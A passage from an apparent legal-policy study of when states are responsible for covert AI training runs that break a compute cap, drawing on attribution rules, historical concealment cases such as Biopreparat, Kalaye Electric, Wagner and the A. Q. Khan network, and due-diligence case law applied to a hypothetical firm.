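Consent and instruction can be hard to tell apart. In 1960 a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina, and Israel later put him on trial. Israel's foreign minister called the captors volunteers. A Security Council resolution implied that the Israeli government had at least known about the plan and consented to it. The International Law Commission thought the captors might have been acting on Israel's instructions, but added that a state's later adoption of an act can settle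 such doubts.

If Firm F acted entirely alone, State A's responsibility for the training depends on what it does after discovering the model. State A does not adopt the training by seizing the model as evidence or ordering its deletion. If it announces that the run was a national project and defends it, the run is attributable to State A, probably from the start. The case is less clear if the army quietly uses the finished model. A state can benefit from a violation without accepting responsibility for it, although a tribunal might infer adoption from the state's conduct as a whole. If a ministry continues the training, that further work is State A's own act under Article 4, whether or not the original run is attributable to it.

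### How governments influence AI companies in practice

Governments already own shares in technology companies. In August 2025 the United States government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also trains large AI models. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor bought only 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary but gained one of its three board seats. The smaller stake came with a more direct say in the company's affairs, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to influence. Neither stake would make a training run attributable to the state unless the government had used its shares or its director to bring about that run.

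China also has Communist Party committees inside companies. Its company law requires companies to provide the conditions for party organisations to operate, and the party's constitution calls for an organisation wherever there are at least three party members. A lawyer might argue that party bodies are organs of the Chinese state, because the party leads the government in practice and the International Law Commission accepts that practice as well as law can determine what counts as an organ. But a committee in a private company may consist of ordinary employees, and its existence shows only that the party had a way to pass on an instruction. An accuser would still need evidence of the instruction itself, such as minutes recording an order from party leaders to begin the training run.

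Defence contracts give governments financial influence over companies. In July 2025 the United States Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies depend on the American government far less than the contras did, and even the contras' dependence was not enough to attribute their acts to the United States. The terms of a contract matter more than its value. A state would be much more exposed to legal responsibility if its defence department approved each training run than if the department bought access to a finished model.

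A government can use emergency powers to order a private company to do work. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 gave the president power to require companies to accept certain contracts and put them ahead of other work. If a president used such a power to order a training run above the cap, the company would be acting on the state's instructions, and the written order would be strong evidence of that. If the order only gave the company priority for chips, the order would be an act of the state, but the training would still be the company's own. An unused power does not make any training attributable to the state, because Article 8 requires the company to have in fact acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

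In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A reporting rule like this would not make a company's training attributable to the state, but a government that had received a report of a training run could hardly claim not to have known about it.

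## How have states hidden their own programmes behind companies?

If a ministry orders a company to exceed a compute cap, the state is responsible for the training run, but anyone accusing the state first has to find out about the order. In three well-documented cases, governments hid their part in secret work but outsiders eventually learned the truth. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons through a supposedly civilian organisation, Iran tested uranium centrifuges at a supposed watch factory, and Russia fought abroad through a supposedly private group. These cases leave out covers that never failed, so they probably make such deception look harder than it is.

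### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The treaty therefore allowed laboratories to study dangerous bacteria and gave foreign inspectors no right to enter them.

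The Soviet government used this gap by presenting Biopreparat, a large research organisation, as civilian. Its institutes had believable medical purposes. The one at Obolensk, south of Moscow, was supposed to develop ways to prevent, diagnose and treat diseases such as anthrax, according to Newsweek's *Planning a Plague*. Biopreparat could hardly have claimed to be a private business in a state-run economy, so the government disguised the purpose of the work rather than the ownership of the laboratories.

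The Soviet state's role was extensive. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces Biopreparat to a top-secret edict of 1971. The armed forces' General Staff set up a new directorate to run the expanded weapons programme. Biopreparat was one of the programme's four main parts, alongside those of the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the whole workforce at 65,000. Seven or eight reserve factories could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

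The government also hid the programme from many of its own people. It classified the work more highly than nuclear weapons, and even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know how leaders made decisions about it. An employee could therefore have described the experiments in detail without being able to prove who had ordered them. Former scientists also told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, where officers claimed that the United States was doing the same work.

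Suspicion began with an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, but the National Security Archive, an American research institute, points out that a military biological weapons facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. Western governments got much better evidence in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Newsweek reported that American and British experts who visited the institute at Obolensk in January 1991 found an aerosol chamber and a reinforced chamber for test explosions, which did not fit the institute's official purpose. Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992 after 17 years in Biopreparat, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work.

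The Soviet Union was in breach from 1975, when the convention came into force, and its leaders denied this until the country dissolved, even after Pasechnik defected. American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly told them that it didn't exist, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Leitenberg adds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev too, so he may not have known everything.

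Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992 under American pressure. That September his deputy foreign minister said that offensive work had continued from 1946 until March 1992 and had violated the convention (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

Russia faced few consequences for the violation. It promised to open its military laboratories, but the talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. American and European aid programmes even helped to convert Biopreparat's institutes to civilian work. According to Zilinskas, senior officials under Vladimir Putin went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

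### Kalaye Electric

Kalaye Electric was an Iranian state company, under the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, that looked like a small manufacturer in Tehran. Between 1997 and 2002 it was the country's main site for assembling and testing centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to raise the share of the isotope that fuels reactors and, at higher concentrations, bombs. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, says the company was reportedly registered as a watch factory. The name means "electric goods", and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Kalaye Electric* (2005) suggests that Iran chose it as a disguise.

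An Iranian opposition group publicly named the workshop in February 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to visit and take environmental samples, which involves wiping surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium. Iran replied that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material.

That answer also gave Iran a legal reason to refuse visits and sampling. Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made parts, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran argued that it would have to accept such visits and sampling only under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access and that Iran had not yet joined.

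Iran then gave inspectors access in stages. In March it let them into part of the site but kept them out of one building, saying it was used for storage and nobody had the keys. In May it opened the whole workshop but did not allow samples, and in July it refused them again. When inspectors took samples in August, they noticed "considerable modification of the premises", according to the IAEA's August report. Iran said it was converting a storage area into a laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*, walls were gone and much of the complex was freshly painted.

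The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Inspectors had found other problems with Iran's account. About 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas were missing from two cylinders, and Iran blamed leaking valves. The IAEA's centrifuge experts also thought nobody could have developed machines like Iran's without testing them on uranium gas.

In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas, and its officials later explained that the tests had used the missing 1.9 kilograms. Earlier that month Iran had told inspectors that it had scrapped the workshop's centrifuges. But according to the IAEA's November report, it had stored them elsewhere in Tehran, and it showed them to the inspectors at the end of October.

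Some of the particles were highly enriched, which raised the possibility that Iran had secretly made material close to weapons grade. Iran blamed contamination on imported centrifuge parts, and in 2005 the IAEA concluded that this was probably right. But Iran had needed to explain the particles, and by then its story about the workshop was already changing. Ambiguous evidence can therefore help inspectors if the state has to account for it.

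Iran kept up its denials about Kalaye for about eight months after the opposition group named the company. By then, the centrifuge programme had existed for 18 years. The IAEA found that Iran should have declared the test facility and had obstructed inspections through concealment. Iran agreed in November 2003 to suspend enrichment. The United Nations Security Council listed Kalaye for an asset freeze in 2006. The company came off the list in 2023 and returned in September 2025. The U.S. Treasury Department also sanctioned Kalaye in 2007, partly on the ground that it was owned or controlled by Iran's atomic energy organisation or acted on its behalf.

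### The Wagner Group

The Wagner Group was a Russian mercenary force that fought in Ukraine from 2014 and later in Syria, Libya and several other African countries. Russia presented it as a private matter, even though Russian law makes mercenary work a crime. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman whose companies supplied meals to the Russian army, denied any link to Wagner for years and sued journalists who reported one. In January 2020 President Putin said that any Russians fighting in Libya did not represent the Russian state or receive money from it.

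Wagner depended heavily on the Russian military. It trained at Molkino in southern Russia, next to a military intelligence special forces base, and Russian military aircraft carried its men and equipment. In 2020 the United States military published images of fighter jets and said that Russia had sent them to Libya to support Wagner after crews in Syria painted over their Russian markings.

In February 2018, a force that included Wagner fighters attacked a position held by American troops and their allies in eastern Syria. American officers contacted the Russian command, which said the attackers were not its people. The Americans then bombed the attackers, killing dozens and by some estimates hundreds. Because Russia had disowned the fighters, it could not easily protect them or protest at their deaths.

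Journalists and foreign governments gradually exposed Wagner's links to the Russian military, using flight records, leaked documents, photographs and interviews with former fighters. The European Union imposed sanctions on Wagner in December 2021, but the Russian government continued to distance itself from the group. Prigozhin admitted in September 2022 that he had founded Wagner in 2014. In June 2023, he led a brief armed mutiny against Russia's military leadership. Three days after it ended, Putin told soldiers that the state had fully funded the group and that its fighters had received about 86 billion roubles (roughly $1 billion) in pay and bonuses over the previous year. Disclosing the payments allowed him to present the mutineers as ungrateful employees of the state.

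Putin's admission that the Russian state had paid Wagner's fighters came about nine years after the group's first operations, but it does not make everything Wagner did an act of the state. As with the contras, funding alone does not prove effective control. An accuser would have a stronger case over an assault in Ukraine that Russian commanders had planned than over a killing in Mali that a Wagner unit had decided on alone. Putin also did not clearly adopt any particular act as Russia's own when he made the admission.

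### The allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a private Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US State Department official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went beyond letting the military use models that anyone can download. According to the official, DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related organisations, and had provided technology services to military research institutes.

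The official also accused DeepSeek of trying to get around American export controls. It had allegedly used shell companies in Southeast Asia to seek advanced chips, and wanted to use American chips remotely in data centres there. The official said DeepSeek had access to large numbers of H100s, which the United States had barred Nvidia from selling to China.

DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement records. A mention of DeepSeek in such a record may mean that it sold something to the military, or that a military hospital wanted a contractor to install a freely available model. The official did not say whether the attempts to obtain chips through shell companies had succeeded.

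Even if every allegation were true, DeepSeek's training runs would not automatically be acts of the Chinese state. The alleged help to the military does not show that the state ordered or controlled the training, because a company can sell services to an army and still decide for itself which models to train. The claim about chips concerns American export rules, which China has not promised to enforce, and a company may use shell companies for its own commercial reasons.

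The distinction would matter under a compute cap such as the one in the MIRI draft, which would have banned the run that produced DeepSeek-V3. If such a cap had bound China at the time, other states would have wanted to know whether the government had ordered the run. A contract between the company and the army would be evidence of this only if it required a run above the cap. Better evidence would be minutes showing that officials had set the size of the run, or emails in which the company asked them for permission to start.

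An accuser could also try to show that the company was a front for the state. A secret founding order like the 1971 edict on Biopreparat would be strong evidence, particularly if officials also appointed the managers, paid for the work and chose the research. None of the allegations reported in June 2025 went that far.

### Would covert AI training leave similar traces?

The Soviet Union and Iran mainly hid what their organisations were doing. Once the weapons work or the uranium tests were discovered, neither state could plausibly say that a company had acted alone. Russia could not hide that Wagner was fighting, so it denied its connection with the group. A government could conceal a training run and, if inspectors found it, blame the company.

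| What helped to expose the programme | Example | Closest equivalent in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| An insider who left | Pasechnik's defection from Biopreparat | An engineer who worked on the run |
| Equipment that did not fit the cover story | The test chambers at Obolensk | Little, because lawful and unlawful training use the same chips |
| Missing material | The uranium gas used at Kalaye | Chips that a supplier sold but nobody can locate |
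| Physical residue | The uranium particles at Kalaye | Logs, saved copies of the model and the model itself |
| Help from state forces | The jets sent to support Wagner | Chips or electricity supplied by a ministry |

AI training differs most from nuclear work in the residue it leaves. Iran rebuilt part of Kalaye and still left uranium behind, but the operator of a cluster can wipe its disks in hours, and the chips' working memory empties when the power goes off. The operator would want to keep the finished model but could easily move it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who found a hidden model could count its parameters, but would also need to know how much data it was trained on to estimate the FLOP used in training.

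Delay would also help the violator of a training cap more than it helped Iran. About six months passed between the IAEA's first request for samples at Kalaye and its inspectors taking them. In that time, 1,000 H100s could perform six times the computation allowed by a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the operator could then erase the records and put the chips to lawful use.

With so little residue, inspectors would have to rely more on chip records and on people. Missing chips can suggest that someone has broken the cap, but evidence of who gave the orders is more likely to come from people and can take much longer to emerge. Researchers obtained important Soviet Central Committee documents on the biological weapons programme only in 2006, 17 years after Pasechnik defected. When Putin acknowledged paying Wagner, he did so for his own political reasons, not because an investigator had forced him to.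 Inspectors might therefore find a hidden cluster within weeks but be unable to prove for years that a ministry had ordered the training.

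## What does a state owe when a firm acts on its own?

Other states may never prove that a government ordered a company's covert training run, but they can still accuse the government of failing to stop it. They would have to show that the government owed a duty of due diligence and did not meet it.

Courts and arbitrators have decided cases of this kind since 1872. They have not settled on a single formula, but their decisions suggest that a state breaches the duty when four conditions hold:

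- an international rule required it to prevent the conduct or the harm
- it knew of the danger, or had enough information that it should have known
- it had the means to do something about it
- it did less than the risk called for

### The *Alabama*

During the American Civil War, agents of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, ordered warships from private shipyards in Britain, which was neutral. In the summer of 1862, American diplomats warned the British government about a ship under construction near Liverpool and handed over sworn statements about its purpose. The government's lawyers were slow to advise, and the ship sailed before officials could detain it. It picked up its guns in the Azores, took the name *Alabama* and captured or destroyed more than sixty American merchant ships.

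Britain and the United States later sent the dispute to arbitration. Their 1871 Treaty of Washington required a neutral government to use "due diligence" to stop people in its jurisdiction from equipping any ship that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a friendly country. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva found that Britain had failed in this duty over the *Alabama* and two other ships, and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. They rejected the American claims over several other ships.

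Britain had argued that its law gave officials too little power to seize the ship. The arbitrators held that a state's own law was no excuse, as judges later did in the *Wimbledon* case. They also held that a neutral had to take care in proportion to the danger its carelessness would create for the countries at war.

*Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) traces such duties to sovereignty. A state has authority over its territory, and in return it must protect the rights of other states there. Ridings leads the International Law Commission's study of the subject, which began in 2025.

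### Companies that pollute a neighbour

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned a private Canadian company that smelted lead and zinc a few miles north of the American border. Its sulphur dioxide damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The injury had to be serious, and the evidence for it clear and convincing. The tribunal limited the smelter's emissions and made Canada responsible for the company's compliance.

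In *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) treats *Trail Smelter* as an early decision on due diligence. The case is an imperfect example because Canada had already agreed to pay for past damage and the tribunal did not have to decide how careful the Canadian government had been.

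The International Court of Justice looked more closely at a government's supervision of companies in *Pulp Mills* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two European companies to build mills on a river shared with Argentina, and one of the mills opened. Argentina complained that Uruguay had not consulted it properly and had allowed pollution. The court held that Uruguay had broken a treaty by authorising the work before informing the two countries' joint river commission, but it found no proof that Uruguay had been careless about pollution.

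The court explained that a diligent state must adopt suitable rules and show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private operators. A state that wrote a compute cap into its law but never inspected a data centre would therefore meet only part of this duty. *Pulp Mills* also shows that a state can supervise a company adequately and still be in breach for not telling its neighbour in time.

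### When a government should have known

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 people and injuring 42. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania was responsible, although nobody could establish who had laid the mines. Britain suggested that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's agreement. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships in a Yugoslav port. The judges considered this too little evidence to prove such a serious charge.

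Britain also argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The judges refused to infer that knowledge from the mines' location alone. A state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew, or ought to have known, about an unlawful act there, and it does not shift the burden of proof. But other states may ask for an explanation, and the state cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Because a state often cannot collect direct evidence on another's territory, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

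The circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the minelaying was strong. Albania had been watching the channel closely, its forces had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. When British minesweepers found 22 mines in November, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. Naval experts appointed by the court calculated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours and had passed within about 500 metres of the coast. In a test on a moonless night, observers at one Albanian lookout post could see and hear a small ship with its lights off.

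The court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. Even if Albania learned of it only the night before, too late to alert all shipping, it had time to warn the British ships, which its lookouts reported almost two hours before the first explosion. Nobody did. The judges based the duty to warn partly on every state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

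Computer chips in a building are harder to notice than ships off a headland. A tribunal would be more likely to infer that a government knew about a very large site than about 1,000 chips in a warehouse, especially if officials had approved the large site's grid connection.

A group of government experts at the United Nations took a similar approach to cyberattacks in 2021. According to UNIDIR, the group expected a state to act if it knew of an attack from its territory or had been notified of one in good faith, but did not expect it to monitor everything on its networks. These norms are voluntary, but the same approach would suit a compute cap, because a government would find it much harder to claim ignorance after a warning from another state.

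It is less clear how much a government should find out for itself. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026) urges the International Law Commission to examine the "ought to have known" standard more thoroughly. Oyarzábal connects the standard with the vigilance people expect of good government, and he thinks states should know more as technology improves. If tools for locating data centres became cheap and common, a government that had never used them would find it harder to defend its ignorance.

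### What a government could have done

A state that knows about harm by private actors has a duty to act only if it is able to. When militants attacked the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, its staff called the Iranian authorities for help throughout an assault that lasted about three hours, but nobody came. Iranian forces had driven off an earlier attack on the embassy in February, so the government evidently had the means to protect it. In its 1980 judgment, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy because Iran knew its obligations, knew that the staff urgently needed help and was able to provide it.

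In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), Serbia had less direct power because it did not govern the territory where the Srebrenica massacre took place. But it had strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces, and its leaders knew there was a serious risk of atrocities. The court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to stop the killings.

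The judges measured a state's capacity to prevent genocide by its ability to influence the people who might commit it. They also held that a state cannot defend itself by showing that its best efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. By the same reasoning, a government bound by a compute cap could not excuse its inaction by arguing that the company would have finished the model anyway. The government might have been able to cut off the electricity, freeze the company's accounts or alert another government with more influence over the owners.

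### How much effort the risk requires

The court's fullest recent account of due diligence is its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which the General Assembly requested. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but courts and governments give them considerable weight. Under this opinion, the duty to prevent significant environmental harm requires each state to take appropriate measures to the best of its ability. Those measures should take account of science, technology and international standards, and may have to be precautionary. A state may also have to assess risks and to notify and consult other states.

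What a state can reasonably be expected to do depends partly on its resources. A small country with no AI inspectors would owe less under such a duty than the United States or China, but it would still have to do what it could, such as passing a warning to an international inspectorate. Oyarzábal wants the International Law Commission to consider how cooperation can help states that could not meet the duty alone.

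The court called the standard for climate change "stringent" and required heightened vigilance, because it regarded the risk as beyond dispute. Ridings objects that the judges did not explain what a stringent standard requires that an ordinary one does not. A treaty on AI training could avoid that uncertainty by listing the inspections and records it requires.

In its advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ held that a state may be responsible for "not taking the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit private companies' emissions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) notes that the judges made no finding about any particular country. Völkerrechtsblog's *The private life of the ICJ advisory opinion on climate change* adds that they did not suggest that companies have climate obligations of their own and gave little detail about what states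 must do.

### One general duty or many particular ones?

Lawyers disagree about where the duty of due diligence comes from. Some regard it as a general obligation that binds every state whenever somebody uses its territory to violate another state's rights. Their main authority is *Corfu Channel*, and Ridings notes that many governments have adopted its wording in their statements on international law in cyberspace. Others think that due diligence only describes how much effort a state owes under some other rule, such as the Genocide Convention or the duty to prevent environmental harm, and that a state has no duty of due diligence where no such rule applies.

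*Corfu Channel* counts against the view that states have no general duty. The court based Albania's obligations on general principles, including elementary considerations of humanity, and expressly not on the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines, which applied only in wartime. But supporters of a general duty have to explain which rights it protects, a question that Ridings also raises. If any disadvantage to another state triggered the duty, governments would have to police a great deal of ordinary business.

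The International Law Commission has not resolved the disagreement, and the United Nations' online guide *Due diligence in international law* lists its project as work in progress. The Commission discussed Ridings's first report in July 2026, and Oyarzábal agreed with her that it was too early to decide. He also recalled that a study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, had stopped its work on due diligence because it lacked a workable method for comparing different fields of law. According to Ridings, the General Assembly's legal committee will begin discussing her report on 26 October 2026.

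In *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) proposes placing due diligence among the rules that determine when a state is responsible, alongside the rules on attribution. This might make states answerable for more private conduct, but it is not the law today. The International Law Commission considered diligence while drafting the ILC Articles but did not include a provision on it.

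This disagreement would have little practical effect under a well-drafted compute cap. If each party promised to prevent companies in its jurisdiction from exceeding the limit, the treaty itself would create the duty. The source of the duty would matter more if the treaty only forbade the parties themselves to train large models. To object to a private run, other states would then have to rely on the general duty, and the government could reply that a company cannot violate a rule that restricts only states.

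### Firm F attracts attention

Suppose State A's treaty also requires its parties to take all reasonable measures to stop companies from exceeding the cap of 10^24 FLOP. Firm F, acting alone, starts its run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 unregistered H100s in a warehouse. The run will take 29 days.

On the tenth day, an electrician tells the national regulator that he helped install thousands of AI chips in the warehouse, which is supposedly a cold store. The same day, the grid operator reports that the building is drawing a steady 14 megawatts, several times what it used the year before. Neither report would prove much alone, because the electrician could be mistaken and the cold store could have expanded. Together they make it likely that the warehouse is running AI chips. The judges in *Corfu Channel* relied on this kind of linked evidence.

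Firm F passed the cap on the third day and has now used about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator can no longer prevent the violation, but it can still stop two-thirds of the planned training.

| Regulator's response | Does State A breach its duty to take reasonable measures? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It files both reports and waits for a routine inspection in three months | Yes | It had a specific warning and the power to act |
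| It writes to Firm F, accepts the reply that the load comes from new freezers, and closes the file | Probably | It could easily have checked the reply |
| It inspects within two days, stops the run, secures the chips and informs the other parties | No | It took the measures reasonably available |

Waiting for the routine inspection resembles Britain's delay over the *Alabama*. The decisive papers reached the government's lawyers only about a week before the ship sailed, so a regulator could not defend a three-month delay by saying that it meant to act eventually. State A would be responsible for letting the run continue after the warning, though not for the training itself.

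The letter to Firm F is a closer case, because the regulator did act. A letter might be enough if the tip were vague and the power reading only slightly unusual. Here the tip named a building, the load was large and steady, and the regulator could have compared the meter data with the freezers' specifications or sent an inspector. Firm F also had an obvious reason to lie, and the letter would have alerted it and given it time to wipe its disks and move the model. A tribunal would probably find that State A had not shown the vigilance in enforcement that *Pulp Mills* requires.

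The regulator's quick inspection should satisfy State A's duty even if it fails to contain the model, because an obligation of conduct does not require success. Firm F may, for example, already have copied the partly trained model to a portable drive and sent it abroad. State A would then still have to search for the copy and warn the countries where it might be. If the treaty had instead required State A to guarantee that nobody exceeded the cap, State A would have been in breach since the third day, however well the regulator behaved.

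Under *Corfu Channel*, the chips' presence on State A's territory would not show that it should have found them before the tip. But if the treaty required a register of large clusters and State A had never set one up, the other parties could complain about that failure even if no one had warned State A.

In *Bosnian Genocide*, the court held that a state violates the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. By the same reasoning, if State A ignored a tip about Firm F, but the firm's machines broke down on the second day, before its training exceeded the cap, State A would not have violated a duty to prevent such training. It might still have violated a separate duty to investigate.

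### Does existing law already restrict dangerous training?

A state that has not joined a compute cap has made no promise about the size of training runs. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it must still regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They start from the precautionary principle, under which governments should not delay measures against serious and irreversible harm just because scientists are uncertain about it. The principle developed mostly in environmental law, but they regard it as a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk. They combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. On this argument, governments must regulate private AI developers before anyone has proved that the danger is real.

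Human rights bodies have accepted parts of this reasoning. In 2018 the United Nations Human Rights Committee said that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private people and companies. Druzin and colleagues concede that most experts who warn about extinction from AI do not call it likely, but they reply that governments already prepare for nuclear war without expecting it, and that humanity may get only one chance to keep control of a very advanced system.

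The harm is uncertain, which is still a serious problem for their argument. Druzin and colleagues themselves list extinction by AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and the strict standard in the climate opinion rested on a risk that the court considered "indisputably established". In *Osman* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police violate the right to life by failing to prevent a killing only if they knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person. It found no violation, although the British police had received complaints about a teacher before he shot a pupil and killed the boy's father. A disaster that some future model might cause is much less specific than the risk in *Osman*.

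The precautionary principle is also controversial. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry group, complained that a proposed Californian AI safety law would make developers engage in "speculative fiction". Other critics argue that strict precaution would rule out every option, because regulation has its own risks. For example, blocking a training run might delay a medical discovery.

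Even if states must do something about the risk, they have not agreed on what would be enough. In the climate opinion, the court could refer to treaties and to decades of scientific reports that governments had endorsed. Proposed bans on AI training start at thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and a government might prefer safety tests or compulsory insurance to any limit on computation. Druzin and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI do not directly address extinction. In 2025 California passed a law that makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but one American state's law does not set an international standard. It would therefore be hard to show that existing international law forbids a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

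Existing law probably covers a more specific danger. Suppose a government learned that a company on its territory was training a model to sabotage a neighbouring country's power grid. The government would know about a particular threat to another state's rights and could stop it, so the reasoning in *Corfu Channel* would apply regardless of the model's size.

Luo's 2026 proposal, *From Compute to Coercion*, suggests what a diligent government might do about hostile uses of AI that fall short of armed force, such as influence campaigns and cyber operations. Luo would have governments regulate the cloud companies that rent out computing power, since these companies can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. The rules would be stricter when the possible harm was more severe or more likely, and would also depend on how much the provider knew and controlled. Providers might have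 to report certain high-risk activity or suspend a customer.

Luo does not claim that cloud companies themselves owe due diligence under international law. The proposal applies only where a state already has that duty, so it cannot create the missing obligation to limit training. It would also do little to expose Firm F, which owns its chips and has no cloud provider to report it.

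## Did Pakistan's claim of ignorance about the A. Q. Khan network protect it?

In February 2004 Pakistan's government had to explain how Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had run one of its nuclear laboratories for about 25 years, had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with equipment for enriching uranium. It said Khan had acted without permission and earlier governments had not known the extent of his dealings. Many foreign experts doubted this, yet Pakistan kept its American aid and never let foreign investigators question Khan. The denial was only part of the reason, because the United States also needed Pakistan as an ally and no treaty forbade Pakistan to sell the equipment.

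One of the most detailed public accounts is *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter of *Nuclear Black Markets*, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) published in 2007. Much of the evidence comes from Khan, his business partners and Pakistani officials, who all had reasons to shift the blame, so several important points remain in dispute.

### From buying to selling

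Khan learned about centrifuges in the Netherlands, where he worked for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 and soon took charge of the state laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. In 1981 the country's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, renamed the laboratory Khan Research Laboratories.

Western governments were trying to keep enrichment equipment out of Pakistan, so Khan bought it through brokers and front companies. Pakistan's leaders protected this trade by leaving him largely unsupervised. According to the IISS dossier, he could import and export goods with a freedom no other Pakistani organisation had, and only the president could question his shipments.

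In the mid-1980s Khan's engineers began moving from their first centrifuge, the P-1, to the faster P-2. This left the laboratory with surplus P-1 machines and parts, which Khan could sell through the brokers who had helped him buy equipment.

The first known sale took place in Dubai in 1987. Khan's partners gave Iranian officials a one-page handwritten offer of items ranging from a dismantled sample centrifuge to materials for 2,000 machines. The Iranians reportedly spent $3 million and used the network's list of suppliers to buy other items themselves. In 1994 Iran began receiving parts for another 500 P-1 centrifuges. Pakistan had already used these parts to enrich uranium, which probably explains most of the highly enriched particles that inspectors later found in Iran, including at Kalaye Electric.

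Khan's dealings with North Korea grew out of an official arms deal. Pakistan bought No-dong ballistic missiles from North Korea in the 1990s, and Khan's laboratory was responsible for the missile project. He also gave the North Koreans centrifuges, drawings and training, apparently without involving his foreign partners. Pervez Musharraf, the general who took power in 1999, said in 2005 that Khan had probably transferred a dozen centrifuges, but wrote in his 2006 memoir that the number was nearly two dozen.

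Libya was the network's biggest customer. Its intelligence service contacted Khan in 1997, and Libya later ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. Each has about 100 parts, so the network had to find or make roughly a million components. The network also supplied most of a nuclear weapon design, which Libya eventually handed over in a bag from an Islamabad dry-cleaner's. The American government estimated that Libya had paid at least $100 million.

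### Suppliers who knew and suppliers who didn't

At least 30 companies and middlemen sold goods through the network. They had no strict chain of command, and some worked without Khan at times. Dubai was the centre of the trade. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman whose family company sold computers there, negotiated with customers and arranged for parts to be stored and shipped. An engineering firm in South Africa built a system of pipes for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges. The system filled eleven shipping containers. Turkish workshops assembled motors and electrical equipment.

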